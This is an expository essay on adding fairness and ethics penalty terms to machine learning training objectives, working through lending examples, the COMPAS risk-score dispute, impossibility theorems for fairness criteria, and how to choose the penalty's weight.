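# Ethics penalties in training objectives: what fair machine learning teaches

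## How an ethical penalty enters a training objective

An ethics penalty is a term that developers add to a machine learning model's training objective to worsen the model's score when its outputs show a measured ethical failing. Researchers have studied such terms most closely in fair machine learning, the field that tries to keep automated decisions about loans, jobs, bail and medical care from treating groups of people unequally. In that field, the failing is a difference between groups, such as men and women, and the term is called a fairness penalty. Developers have since tried related terms on game-playing agents and language models. The basic arithmetic is much the same in all these settings, so a lender's model can illustrate it.

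### Training by small steps

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its model takes in facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and postal code, and estimates the chance of repayment as a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to make one number, the loss, as small as possible.

The loss usually measures prediction error. A common choice, cross-entropy, charges −ln(score) for an applicant who repaid and −ln(1 − score) for one who defaulted, then averages over past applicants. A score of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the applicant repaid and 1.61 if the applicant defaulted, so confident mistakes are expensive. For each parameter the computer works out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Every parameter then takes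 a small step against its own slope:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

The computer repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of applicants each time. The procedure needs a number that changes smoothly with the parameters. It works the same whatever that number measures, so developers can add an ethical aim by changing how they calculate the number.

### The second term

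The usual change is an addition:

total = loss + λ × penalty

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the fairness objective as the loss plus λ (lambda) times a penalty. The penalty grows with the measured unfairness, and λ sets how heavily it counts relative to the loss. Choosing λ is itself a hard problem. The slope of the total is the slope of the loss plus λ times the slope of the penalty, so training can follow it by the same procedure it would use for the loss alone.

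To write a fairness penalty, developers first pick a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race across which they will measure fairness. One of the simplest penalties is then the squared difference in average score between two groups:

penalty = (average score in group A − average score in group B)²

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) used this penalty in a network that predicts defaults on small-business loans, comparing rural with non-rural businesses and new businesses with established ones. It applied the penalty to the network's raw scores, before they were converted to probabilities. Squaring the difference gives the penalty a slope at zero, where an absolute difference has a kink and so no defined slope. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017) offers both an absolute and a squared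 version of its penalty, and includes the squared one for this reason.

Suppose the lender has 100 past applicants in each group and a model that returns only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3. In group A, 60 people score 0.8, and in group B, 20 do. The average scores are 0.60 and 0.40, so the gap is 0.20 and the penalty, which is the squared gap, is 0.04. With λ at 10, the penalty adds 0.4 to the total. Halving the gap would cut that to 0.1, which lowers the total as long as the loss rises by less than 0.3. The penalty therefore discourages the gap but does not forbid it. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) note in *fairret* that a penalty becomes equivalent to a prohibition only as λ grows without limit, and only if the penalty is zero exactly when the model meets the fairness criterion.

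The gradient of the penalty with respect to one person's score is 2(a − b)/n for a member of group A and −2(a − b)/n for a member of group B, where a and b are the two groups' average scores and n is the number of people in that person's group. For the lender, these are 0.004 and −0.004. Training steps against the gradient, so the penalty pushes every score in group A down and every score in group B up, by the same amount within each group. If group B had 25 members instead of 100, with the same average, each would get four times the push. The loss moves each score toward what that applicant actually did, while the penalty pushes reliable and unreliable applicants in a group equally. Buyl and colleagues plotted the gradients of several fairness penalties on income data and found that those that penalize the gap directly move scores uniformly up or down within each group and carry little information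 about individuals.

Training cannot set scores one at a time, though. It can only move parameters. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of an applicant's features. The penalty's slope for the weight on one feature is then

2(a − b) × (average of the feature in group A − average of the feature in group B)

The penalty pushes hardest on the features that differ most between the groups, and does not push on a feature whose average is the same in both. The formula does not distinguish a feature that merely stands in for group membership, as a postal code can, from one that is real evidence about repayment, as income may be.

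A group penalty misses differences that average out. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) points out that under such a penalty, a model can overrate some members of one group and make up for it by overrating some members of the other. The paper also describes an individual penalty, which applies separately to each pair of people, one from each group, who have similar outcomes but get different predictions, so the difference in one pair can't cancel the difference in another.

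### What counts as equal treatment

A developer might equalize something other than the average score. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 0.8, refuses everyone who scores 0.3, and somehow knows whether each applicant, including those it refused, would have repaid a loan.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who repay | 60 of 100 = 60% | 40 of 100 = 40% | None (a fact about the groups) |
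| Share approved | 60 of 100 = 60% | 20 of 100 = 20% | Demographic parity: fails |
| False positive rate: share approved among those who default | 12 of 40 = 30% | 4 of 60 = 7% | Equalized odds: fails |
| False negative rate: share refused among those who repay | 12 of 60 = 20% | 24 of 40 = 60% | Equalized odds: fails |
| Share who repay among those scored 0.8 | 48 of 60 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% | Calibration within groups: holds |
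| Share who repay among those scored 0.3 | 12 of 40 = 30% | 24 of 80 = 30% | Calibration within groups: holds |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model predicts. Demographic parity ignores it and requires equal rates of favorable decisions across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Second, if 60 people in group A and 40 in an equally large group B would repay, a lender that predicted every repayment perfectly and approved only those people would violate it. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, attributes the problem to the lack of a link between the criterion and actual outcomes, and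 describes a harm that can result. In lending terms, a lender that approved the same share of each group, but chose carefully in one and at random in the other, would meet demographic parity while building up a bad repayment record for the second group.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Perfect prediction always satisfies it. The lender in the table is far from satisfying it, since people in group B who would repay are three times as likely to be refused as those in group A. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal refusal rates only among people who would repay.

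Calibration within groups is a requirement on the score rather than the decision: a score of 0.8 must mean an 80% chance of repayment in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. The lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, but its decisions fail both of the other tests. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict extends beyond the invented example. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot also have balanced errors, so a developer who writes a penalty has to choose between the two.

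### A smooth stand-in for a yes or no

Most of the rates in the table count decisions, and gradient training cannot work on a count. If a small change to a parameter raises an applicant's score from 0.42 to 0.43 and the cutoff is 0.5, the applicant is still rejected, so the approval rate stays the same and its slope is zero. The rate changes only when a score crosses the cutoff, and then it jumps, which leaves no usable slope either.

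Developers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth quantity that replaces the one they care about. In the lender's penalty, the average score is a surrogate for the approval rate. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues wanted equal accuracy for men and women. Accuracy, like the approval rate, changes in jumps, so they penalized the difference in average loss instead.

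A surrogate can reach zero while the gap it stands for stays wide. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so a penalty on the difference in average scores is zero, yet a lender with a cutoff of 0.5 approves all of group A and only half of group B. A surrogate can follow the decision more closely, but Buyl and colleagues point out that this makes the gradient less useful for training.

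### Other places to intervene

A penalty acts during training, but developers can also change the data beforehand, for instance by adding synthetic medical scans of patients from underrepresented groups. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) combines the two approaches. It transforms the data first, then uses a penalty weighted by λ to check whether a model performs better on the transformed data as λ increases.

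They can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this with a different cutoff for each group and, where necessary, some randomness. If the lender approved two in three of group B's low scorers at random, it would refuse 20% of that group's repayers, the same share as in group A, instead of 60%. It would also make about 37 more loans that end in default.

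Troxell and colleagues list a weakness for each approach. Changing the data can amplify bias. A penalty doesn't guarantee fairness, because it relies on a surrogate for the fairness measure and discourages violations without ruling them out. Adjusting decisions afterwards means working with a model whose training took no account of fairness. In their own test on employee wages, such an adjustment met every fairness constraint but lowered the predicted wages of 319 out of 1,200 people. The difference between the last two approaches matters for whether training can give a model values. Adjusting decisions leaves the model unchanged, while a penalty changes its parameters and so could in principle change more than its decisions.

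### The prejudice remover

The penalty approach goes back to Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, who published a preliminary version in 2011 and *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* in 2012. They started from the failure of a simpler remedy, deleting the protected attribute from the data. In the census records they used, about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. In a simple classifier's predictions, the gap grew to 34 points. With sex deleted from the data, it was still 28 points, because other features carry information about sex. The paper calls this the red-lining effect, after the practice of drawing red lines on maps around minority neighborhoods.

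The prejudice remover penalty is the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute. It measures how much you learn about one from knowing the other, and is zero when the two are independent. Raising the penalty's weight from zero to 30 reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.010, but also reduced accuracy from 0.851 to 0.769.

At the highest weight, much of the gap seems to have closed because the penalized model had almost stopped distinguishing high incomes from low ones. Only about 24% of the people in these records had high incomes, so a model that predicted "low" for everybody would be right about 76% of the time, and the penalized model did barely better than that. The paper's normalized measure of how much the model's predictions revealed about true incomes had dropped from 0.267 to 0.046.

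### Three things a penalty might change

A falling penalty directly shows only that the model's outputs have changed on the training data. Its outputs may not change in new situations, and what it represents internally may not have changed either. A second experiment by Kamishima and colleagues shows all of this in a model small enough to work through by hand.

The experiment used simulated people with two features. The first was a random number, and the second was that same number plus 1 for members of one group and minus 1 for members of the other. The correct answer was yes when the two features added up to zero or more. The model had separate weights for each group. Without a penalty, it gave the two features equal weight, and the reported weights imply a yes for about 69% of the group whose second feature was shifted up and 31% of the other group.

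With a strong penalty, the same calculation gives about 40% in both groups, but the model relied on the group difference more heavily than before. The weight on the shifted feature went from about 11 to about −53, close in size to the weight on the other feature. The model was subtracting one feature from the other, which leaves almost nothing but the group shift, and then canceling that shift with a constant of about 54 whose sign depended on the group. Kamishima and colleagues instead took the new weights as a sign that the model "tries to ignore features that depend on a sensitive feature".

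Such a balance is fragile. If the shift in new data were 1.1 instead of 1, it would no longer cancel out, and the same weights would produce a yes for about 98% of the group with the downward shift and fewer than 1% of the other group. Developers could not have seen this problem in the training data, because the penalty there was close to its minimum.

Larger models can also satisfy a penalty without achieving its purpose. Cherepanova and colleagues trained deep networks on chest X-rays and faces, and found that penalties that looked satisfied on the training data often failed to narrow the gap between groups on new images. When they instead removed gender information from a face recognition network's internal features, its accuracy for men and women did not reliably become more equal. Liu and colleagues treat penalties on internal features as a separate family from those that match predictions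 across groups and those that reduce the dependence between prediction and attribute. Satisfying a penalty on internal features does not guarantee that the outputs will meet a fairness criterion, or vice versa.

### From a penalty to a value

Saying that a model values fair treatment means, at least, that its outputs tend toward fair treatment across situations, including those nobody measured. This is a stronger claim than saying that it scores well on a fairness measure. The argument that a penalty can produce this tendency rests on three premises.

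1. **The term measures what is ethically at stake.** Equal approval rates may not be what fairness requires, and better criteria depend on the records. Kamishima and colleagues give the example of a bank that has unfairly rejected people whose loans it should have approved. Its records then contain wrong answers, and error rates computed from them will be wrong too.

2. **Training lowers the term by removing the cause of the failing, and not by a detour.** A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds. Troxell and colleagues ran into this with their loan data, where small increases in λ often produced a model that predicted default for every applicant or for none. A penalty built from decisions, outcomes and group membership alone cannot register the difference, because it contains no information about how the model reached its decisions.

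3. **The change carries over to cases that nobody measured.** These include new applicants, groups that the penalty left out, and kinds of decision that never came up in training.

A penalty shapes what a model values only if all three conditions hold. If any of them fails, the penalty may still improve the measured quantity and benefit applicants, but that improvement is not evidence that the model has acquired a value.

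## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met at once

Several fairness criteria are reasonable measures of what is ethically at stake. The conflict between them became public in 2016, in a dispute over a risk score that American courts use.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe, computes the score from a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

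The news organization ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with court and jail records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of high risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A positive prediction is bad for the defendant, unlike in the lending example, where it meant a loan.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
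|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share flagged among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR): share not flagged among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share with a new arrest among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the error rates, which showed that among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which showed that a high-risk label predicted a new arrest roughly equally well for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. ProPublica replied that this was how judges who use the score see it, and that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal sees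 it very differently.

Criminal history explains only part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge. The paper also shows how such a gap can affect sentences. If a court gives flagged defendants the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest, the average sentences of the two groups' non-reoffenders differ by the length of that range times the gap in false positive rates. For a range of zero to 12 months and the gap in the table, the difference is about two and a half months.

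### One equation behind both complaints

Both complaints describe the same table correctly, and a little algebra shows why they tend to arrive together. Take a group of n people in which a share p has the outcome. A predictor catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes p × n × (1 − FNR) correct flags. PPV is the correct share of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p) × n people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

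FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova's identity assumes nothing about how the predictor works, so it applies to a neural network, a questionnaire or a parole board. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates, p, are also equal.

Suppose a predictor has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome and the predictor flags 300 of them. With a PPV of 80%, it also wrongly flags 75 of the 500 people without the outcome, so the FPR is 15%. In the second group, 200 people have the outcome and the predictor flags 120 of them. It also wrongly flags 30 of the 800 people without the outcome, so the FPR is 3.75%. A person without the outcome is therefore four times as likely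 to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

A developer who wants to close that gap has to give something up:

- **Equal FNR.** With PPV held at 80%, the first group's FPR falls to 3.75% only if its FNR rises to 85%, so that the predictor misses 425 of 500 people. Raising the second group's rate to 15% is impossible. Even if the predictor caught all 200 people with the outcome, a PPV of 80% would allow only 50 wrong flags, or 6.25%.
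- **Equal PPV.** With both error rates held equal at 15% and 40%, the predictor makes 120 wrong flags in the second group alongside its 120 correct ones. A flag then means an 80% risk in one group and a 50% risk in the other.

Chouldechova leans toward giving up equal positive predictive value (PPV), at least in some cases, because sacrificing one error rate to fix the other may only shift the harm between non-reoffenders and reoffenders.

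In the COMPAS data, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a large gap in false positive rates. If the score had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the identity implies that the false positive rate would have been 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a conflict between fairness criteria that apply to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cutoff. They require calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: the average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets the conditions, but it doesn't help a judge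 distinguish one person from another.

The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate p. Write y for the average score of people with the outcome and x for the average of the rest. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so the right-hand side is the same, and therefore so is p. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, which leaves the fraction undefined.

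The theorem applies only when calibration and equal error rates are both required of the same thing, either the score or the decision. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) points out that calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates in the decisions based on them. A court could keep a calibrated score and set a different cutoff for each group so that the error rates matched. It would then treat people with the same score differently. If base rates differed, Chouldechova's identity means its decisions also could not have equal PPV unless they were perfect. A developer therefore has somewhat more room than people often take the theorem to allow, but some people could still object to the result.

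### Equality within a tolerance

Few regulators would object to a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, so it matters whether the criteria conflict only when equality must be exact. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict extends to approximate equality. As the permitted error shrinks toward zero, the criteria can all be met only if the data come ever closer to perfect prediction or equal base rates. The proof leaves open what happens at the tolerances people actually use.

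Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, took up that question. For equal FPR, equal FNR and equal overall accuracy they found a formula. If each may differ by up to γ between groups, and the base rates differ by d, then the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

When base rates differ by 20 points, a one-point tolerance admits 19% of the pairs and a five-point tolerance admits 75%. The paper had no formula for the case with PPV in place of accuracy, so it used a computer to count solutions on a grid. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314.

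In the COMPAS data, it is arithmetically possible to bring the FPR, FNR and PPV for Black and white defendants within a few points of each other. If the score had flagged 903 Black defendants correctly and 508 wrongly, instead of 1,369 and 805, and its flags on white defendants had stayed the same, the FPR for Black defendants would have been 28%, the FNR 52% and the PPV 64%, each within five points of the figure for white defendants. The score would have wrongly flagged about 300 fewer people and missed about 470 more who had a new arrest. This calculation doesn't show whether COMPAS can sort people well enough to achieve these rates.

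The same caution applies to Bell and colleagues' tests on real data. They looked for lists of people, such as loan applicants or students, that met all three criteria within tolerance and without any loss of PPV, given that 30% of each list had to be errors. In Taiwanese loan records, where 21% of women and 24% of men had the outcome, a suitable list existed at every length. In German exam results from Ukraine, where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, none existed at any length. There was also no suitable list for men and women in the Ukrainian language exam, although the base rates of 4% and 11% are only about six points apart. The identity explains this because it depends on p/(1 − p), which more than doubles between 4% and 11%. Even when a suitable list exists, a model may not be able to find it. Bell and colleagues note that a function that looks people up by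 their row number would count.

When base rates differ moderately, then, the theorem is less of an obstacle than people often assume. It still applies, and setting the tolerance requires judging how much inequality is acceptable. In the COMPAS calculation, Black defendants would still have had the higher false positive rate.

### A fair predictor that fails ten criteria

One philosophical response is to deny that fairness requires all the criteria. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven and argues that none is necessary for fair prediction, except perhaps calibration within groups.

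The argument uses an invented case. Each person receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious predictor uses the labeled chance as its score and predicts heads when the score is above 0.5, regardless of the room. No predictor could do better, and it is hard to see whom this one could treat unfairly. Suppose chance produces the following result.

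| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Expected heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Calibration within groups | Holds | Holds |

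The predictor is calibrated but fails the other ten criteria, including both ProPublica's and Northpointe's. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorem does not explain these failures. A predictor could satisfy all the criteria in this case by scoring everybody 0.5, but it would then ignore the labels. A penalty on the gap in false negative rates would push toward that kind of solution, and on Hedden's view it would make a fair predictor worse without making it fairer.

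Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, not to what a judge or bank does with them, and only to unfairness to individuals because of their group. Hedden allows that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but denies that the gap is itself unfair.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply that the label on a person's coin gives that person's own chance, whereas courts and lenders estimate a person's chance from the records of similar people. They argue that this difference matters morally, and that group criteria may therefore still be relevant to most real uses of prediction.

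In the example, Room B is harder to predict because its coins are closer to even. A lender's scores for one group might bunch in the middle because the lender has kept poor records on that group or hasn't bothered to look for information. Calibration can't distinguish these cases. As Petersen and colleagues observe, a model that gives every member of a group that group's base rate is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. They would also require a score to separate people with the outcome from people without it about equally well in each group. But the coin predictor fails this requirement. Given one random flip that landed heads and one that landed tails, it ranks them correctly 80% of the time in Room A and 60% in Room B, counting ties as half. Deciding whether such a gap is unfair requires knowing where the uncertainty comes from, which a group penalty can't take into account.

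Other philosophers accept fewer criteria but choose different ones. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, treats equal predictive values as the only test of whether a procedure is non-discriminatory, which is close to Northpointe's position, and handles the burdens on individuals through separate principles of distributive justice. Hedden's coin example counts against this test too, because the predictive values differ between the two rooms (75% and 60%). Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts the whole project on the ground that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a hazy connection with what happens to people. The use of risk scores in courts gives this doubt some support. Chouldechova notes that some scores are used to direct supervision and help toward offenders. When a high score brings help, the people with a grievance are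 those who needed help but scored low.

### Where the base rates come from

The theorem applies because base rates differ between groups. In the COMPAS data, these rates are based on arrests, though the argument so far has treated them as rates of reoffending. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people who reoffend are never recorded as reoffenders. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, the records will exaggerate the difference between groups.

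Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 32% and 20%. The true base rates are equal, so the theorem's exception applies, but a developer who had only the records would see a conflict between the criteria. A score calibrated to the records would rate the first group as riskier on average, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

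Data-processing errors can also distort base rates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff inconsistently, which left too many people with new arrests in the sample. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. It barely affects the error rates, since each is calculated only among people with a new arrest or only among people without one. But with the error rates unchanged, the identity implies that the overall PPV falls from about 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore affects the predictive values Northpointe relied on more than the error rates behind ProPublica's central complaint.

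However, error rates also have a weakness. Tolan reports a warning that the police could lower a false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the score then rates as low risk. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest. Arresting another 1,795 innocent, low-scoring Black residents would have cut the rate from 45% to 22%, just below the rate for white defendants, without helping the 805 who were wrongly flagged.

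Even accurate records can show a difference in base rates that past injustice produced. If a city kept one group out of decent jobs and housing, and both affect reoffending, then the difference in risk is real, but the group did not choose it. A developer who picks a fairness criterion is answering, knowingly or not, the moral question of whether a score should pass that difference on to the next decision. Calibration keeps the difference in the scores, while demographic parity removes it from the decisions.

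### Two penalties at once

A developer who cannot choose between criteria might penalize both gaps:

total = loss + λ₁ × (gap in FPR)² + λ₂ × (gap in PPV)²

Training doesn't halt or report a contradiction when two terms conflict. It moves the parameters until the weighted slopes cancel, and stops there.

In the example of two groups of 1,000, we can hold the first group's results fixed and the second group's correct flags at 120, and vary only the second group's wrong flags. The PPV gap is zero with 30 wrong flags, and the FPR gap is zero with 120. If we ignore the prediction loss to keep the arithmetic simple, the total penalty is lowest somewhere between these two numbers.

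| λ₁ relative to λ₂ | Wrong flags in second group | FPR (first group: 15%) | PPV (first group: 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 | 4.4% | 77% |
| 10 times | 81 | 10.1% | 60% |
| 100 times | 116 | 14.5% | 51% |

No setting of the weights removes both gaps, so the disagreement between ProPublica and Northpointe would remain as a disagreement over which weights to use. The result also depends on choices that look technical, such as whether to square the gaps or whether to measure them as differences or ratios. For example, at equal weights the two false positive rates differ by about 11 points, but one is more than three times the other.

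From the first row of the table to the last, wrong flags in the second group rise by 81, with no benefit to anyone in the first group. The objective still improves because it includes a term for the gap between the groups but doesn't measure how the people in them fare.

### From fairness to ethics at large

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that such conflicts extend well beyond fairness. The evidence comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved theorems showing that several principles in this field, each hard to reject, cannot all hold. One theorem uses four principles, and the example below illustrates it with invented numbers for people and welfare.

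1. Start with 1,000 people at welfare 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people with lives just worth living, at welfare 1. Everyone already there gains and the newcomers' lives are good, so this is no worse.
2. Replace the unequal population with an equal one of the same size, with everyone at 2. For a large enough number of added people, aversion to inequality makes this at least as good.
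3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.
4. But some very happy population, say the original thousand, is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.

The four principles therefore imply both that the last population is better than the first and that the first is at least as good as the last, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four.

A loss plus weighted penalties is such a ranking, because it gives every outcome a single number. Eckersley concludes that it must violate at least one of the principles wherever they apply. Learning the objective from human feedback does not help if the result is still a single ranking, and neither does fixing the relative weights of different goods. For example, a weighting of total against average well-being could look sensible for today's population, but if technology allowed a far larger population, the total would dominate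 the average.

Eckersley proposes an objective that is explicitly uncertain. One version lets the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the principles must then hold only uncertainly, because if only one did, the others would chain together and settle the comparison it left open. Another version attaches a probability to each comparison. If each of the first n − 1 steps in a cycle has a probability q of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most (n − 1)q. The chance that they all hold, which would violate the last principle, is therefore at least 1 − (n − 1)q. The largest chance of violation is lowest when this bound equals q, which gives q = 1/n. In the four-step cycle above, at least one principle must therefore have at least a 25% chance of being violated. Such a system could act when one option was clearly ahead and otherwise ask a person.

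The analogy between population ethics and a lender's model is weaker than the shared word "impossibility" suggests. The fairness theorem shows that no imperfect predictor has all the desired properties when base rates differ, not that ranking predictors by their weighted gaps leads to a cycle. Such a ranking has no cycle. The one in the last table is consistent, even though its best option does not satisfy everyone. Eckersley conjectures, perhaps correctly, that well-being has yielded more theorems than freedom or knowledge only because economists have spent longer modeling it. The remedy also suits decisions better than training, since gradient descent needs one number to reduce. A developer who averages over several uncertain rankings to get that number is choosing weights again.

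### Whether the conflict is useful

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) propose keeping conflicting fairness measures rather than treating the conflict as a defect. Their moral reason is that people mean different things by fairness, so deleting a criterion to restore consistency also deletes somebody's view. Their reason based on knowledge is that no single formula fully captures a concept like fairness, so several together preserve more of it. These are good reasons to measure and publish several gaps. A county that had seen both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures before adopting COMPAS would have understood the tool better.

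They are weaker reasons to train on all the gaps at once, and Dai and Xiao offer a third argument for doing that. They argue that when two objectives pull the parameters in opposing directions, neither can dominate, so the model is less able to exploit the quirks of one measure and should generalize better. Their example is a network that learned to label objects in indoor scenes and estimate their distance. A method called PCGrad improved its labeling score by 2.3 percentage points and reduced its distance error by 4 centimeters. But PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other's, so the gain came from reducing the conflict. Both tasks can also improve together, whereas equal PPV and equal error rates cannot both be reached when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, however the gradients are combined.

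In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) replies to Dai and Xiao that people can still build useful systems when objectives conflict, but that somebody has to keep making moral choices to manage the conflicts. Großmann's narrower example is debiasing, the removal of unwanted associations from a model. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Both associations come from how people write, and nothing in the statistics separates them. Choosing which to remove took a judgment that the first is a stereotype and the second is part of the word's meaning. Großmann adds that findings of bias also depend on which attributes, neutral words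 and metrics the researchers choose.

Großmann takes this as support for the claim that alignment with human values is not well defined. The example does not support so broad a claim. Hardly anyone disputes "queen" or "receptionist", and a penalty restricted to undisputed cases would have a clear enough target. Words like "midwife" are harder, because nearly all midwives are women but the definition does not require it. The developer still has to put "midwife" on one list or the other before training begins. Some philosophers propose settling such cases by a fair procedure instead of by finding the correct values. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair procedure.

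## Setting the weight of the penalty

After choosing a fairness criterion, developers still have to choose λ, which sets how much prediction error they will accept for a smaller gap between groups. Suppose a lender has three candidate models and wants two groups' approval rates to differ by at most 0.12.

| Model | Loss | Gap | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.4 | Total at λ = 1 |
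|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.320** | **0.360** | 0.380 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.355 | 0.365 | **0.370** | **0.40** |
| C | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.352 | 0.376 | 0.388 | 0.46 |

C is the best model within the limit, because A exceeds it and B has a higher loss. But no value of λ gives C the lowest total. Choosing C over A raises the loss by 0.04 and narrows the gap by 0.08, which lowers the total only if λ is above 0.5. Choosing C over B lowers the loss by 0.01 and widens the gap by 0.07, which lowers the total only if λ is below about 0.14. As λ rises past one-third, the model with the lowest total changes directly from A to B. Squaring the gaps does not help here, because λ would then have to be both above 1.56 and below 0.84 for C to have the lowest total.

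### Why a weighted sum skips some models

On a graph with the gap on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, and λ sets how steeply it slopes. Minimizing the total means moving this line down, keeping its slope fixed, until any lower position would have no models on or below it. The line then passes through the model with the lowest total. No λ selects C, because C lies above the straight line from A to B. At C's gap of 0.12, that line is at a loss of 0.327, while C's loss is 0.34. If C's loss were 0.32, any λ between 0.25 and 0.43 would select it.

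The three models form a trade-off curve, on which neither the loss nor the gap can improve without the other getting worse. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two can find only models on the convex parts of the curve, which bow toward low loss and a low gap. The curve bulges the other way at C, so no value of λ selects that model.

The lender could get around this by using model B for a random 53% of applicants and model A for the rest. If both models favor the same group, this would give an average gap of 0.12 and an average loss of 0.327, a better result than C's. But the random assignment would be hard to defend to a rejected applicant whom the other model would have approved.

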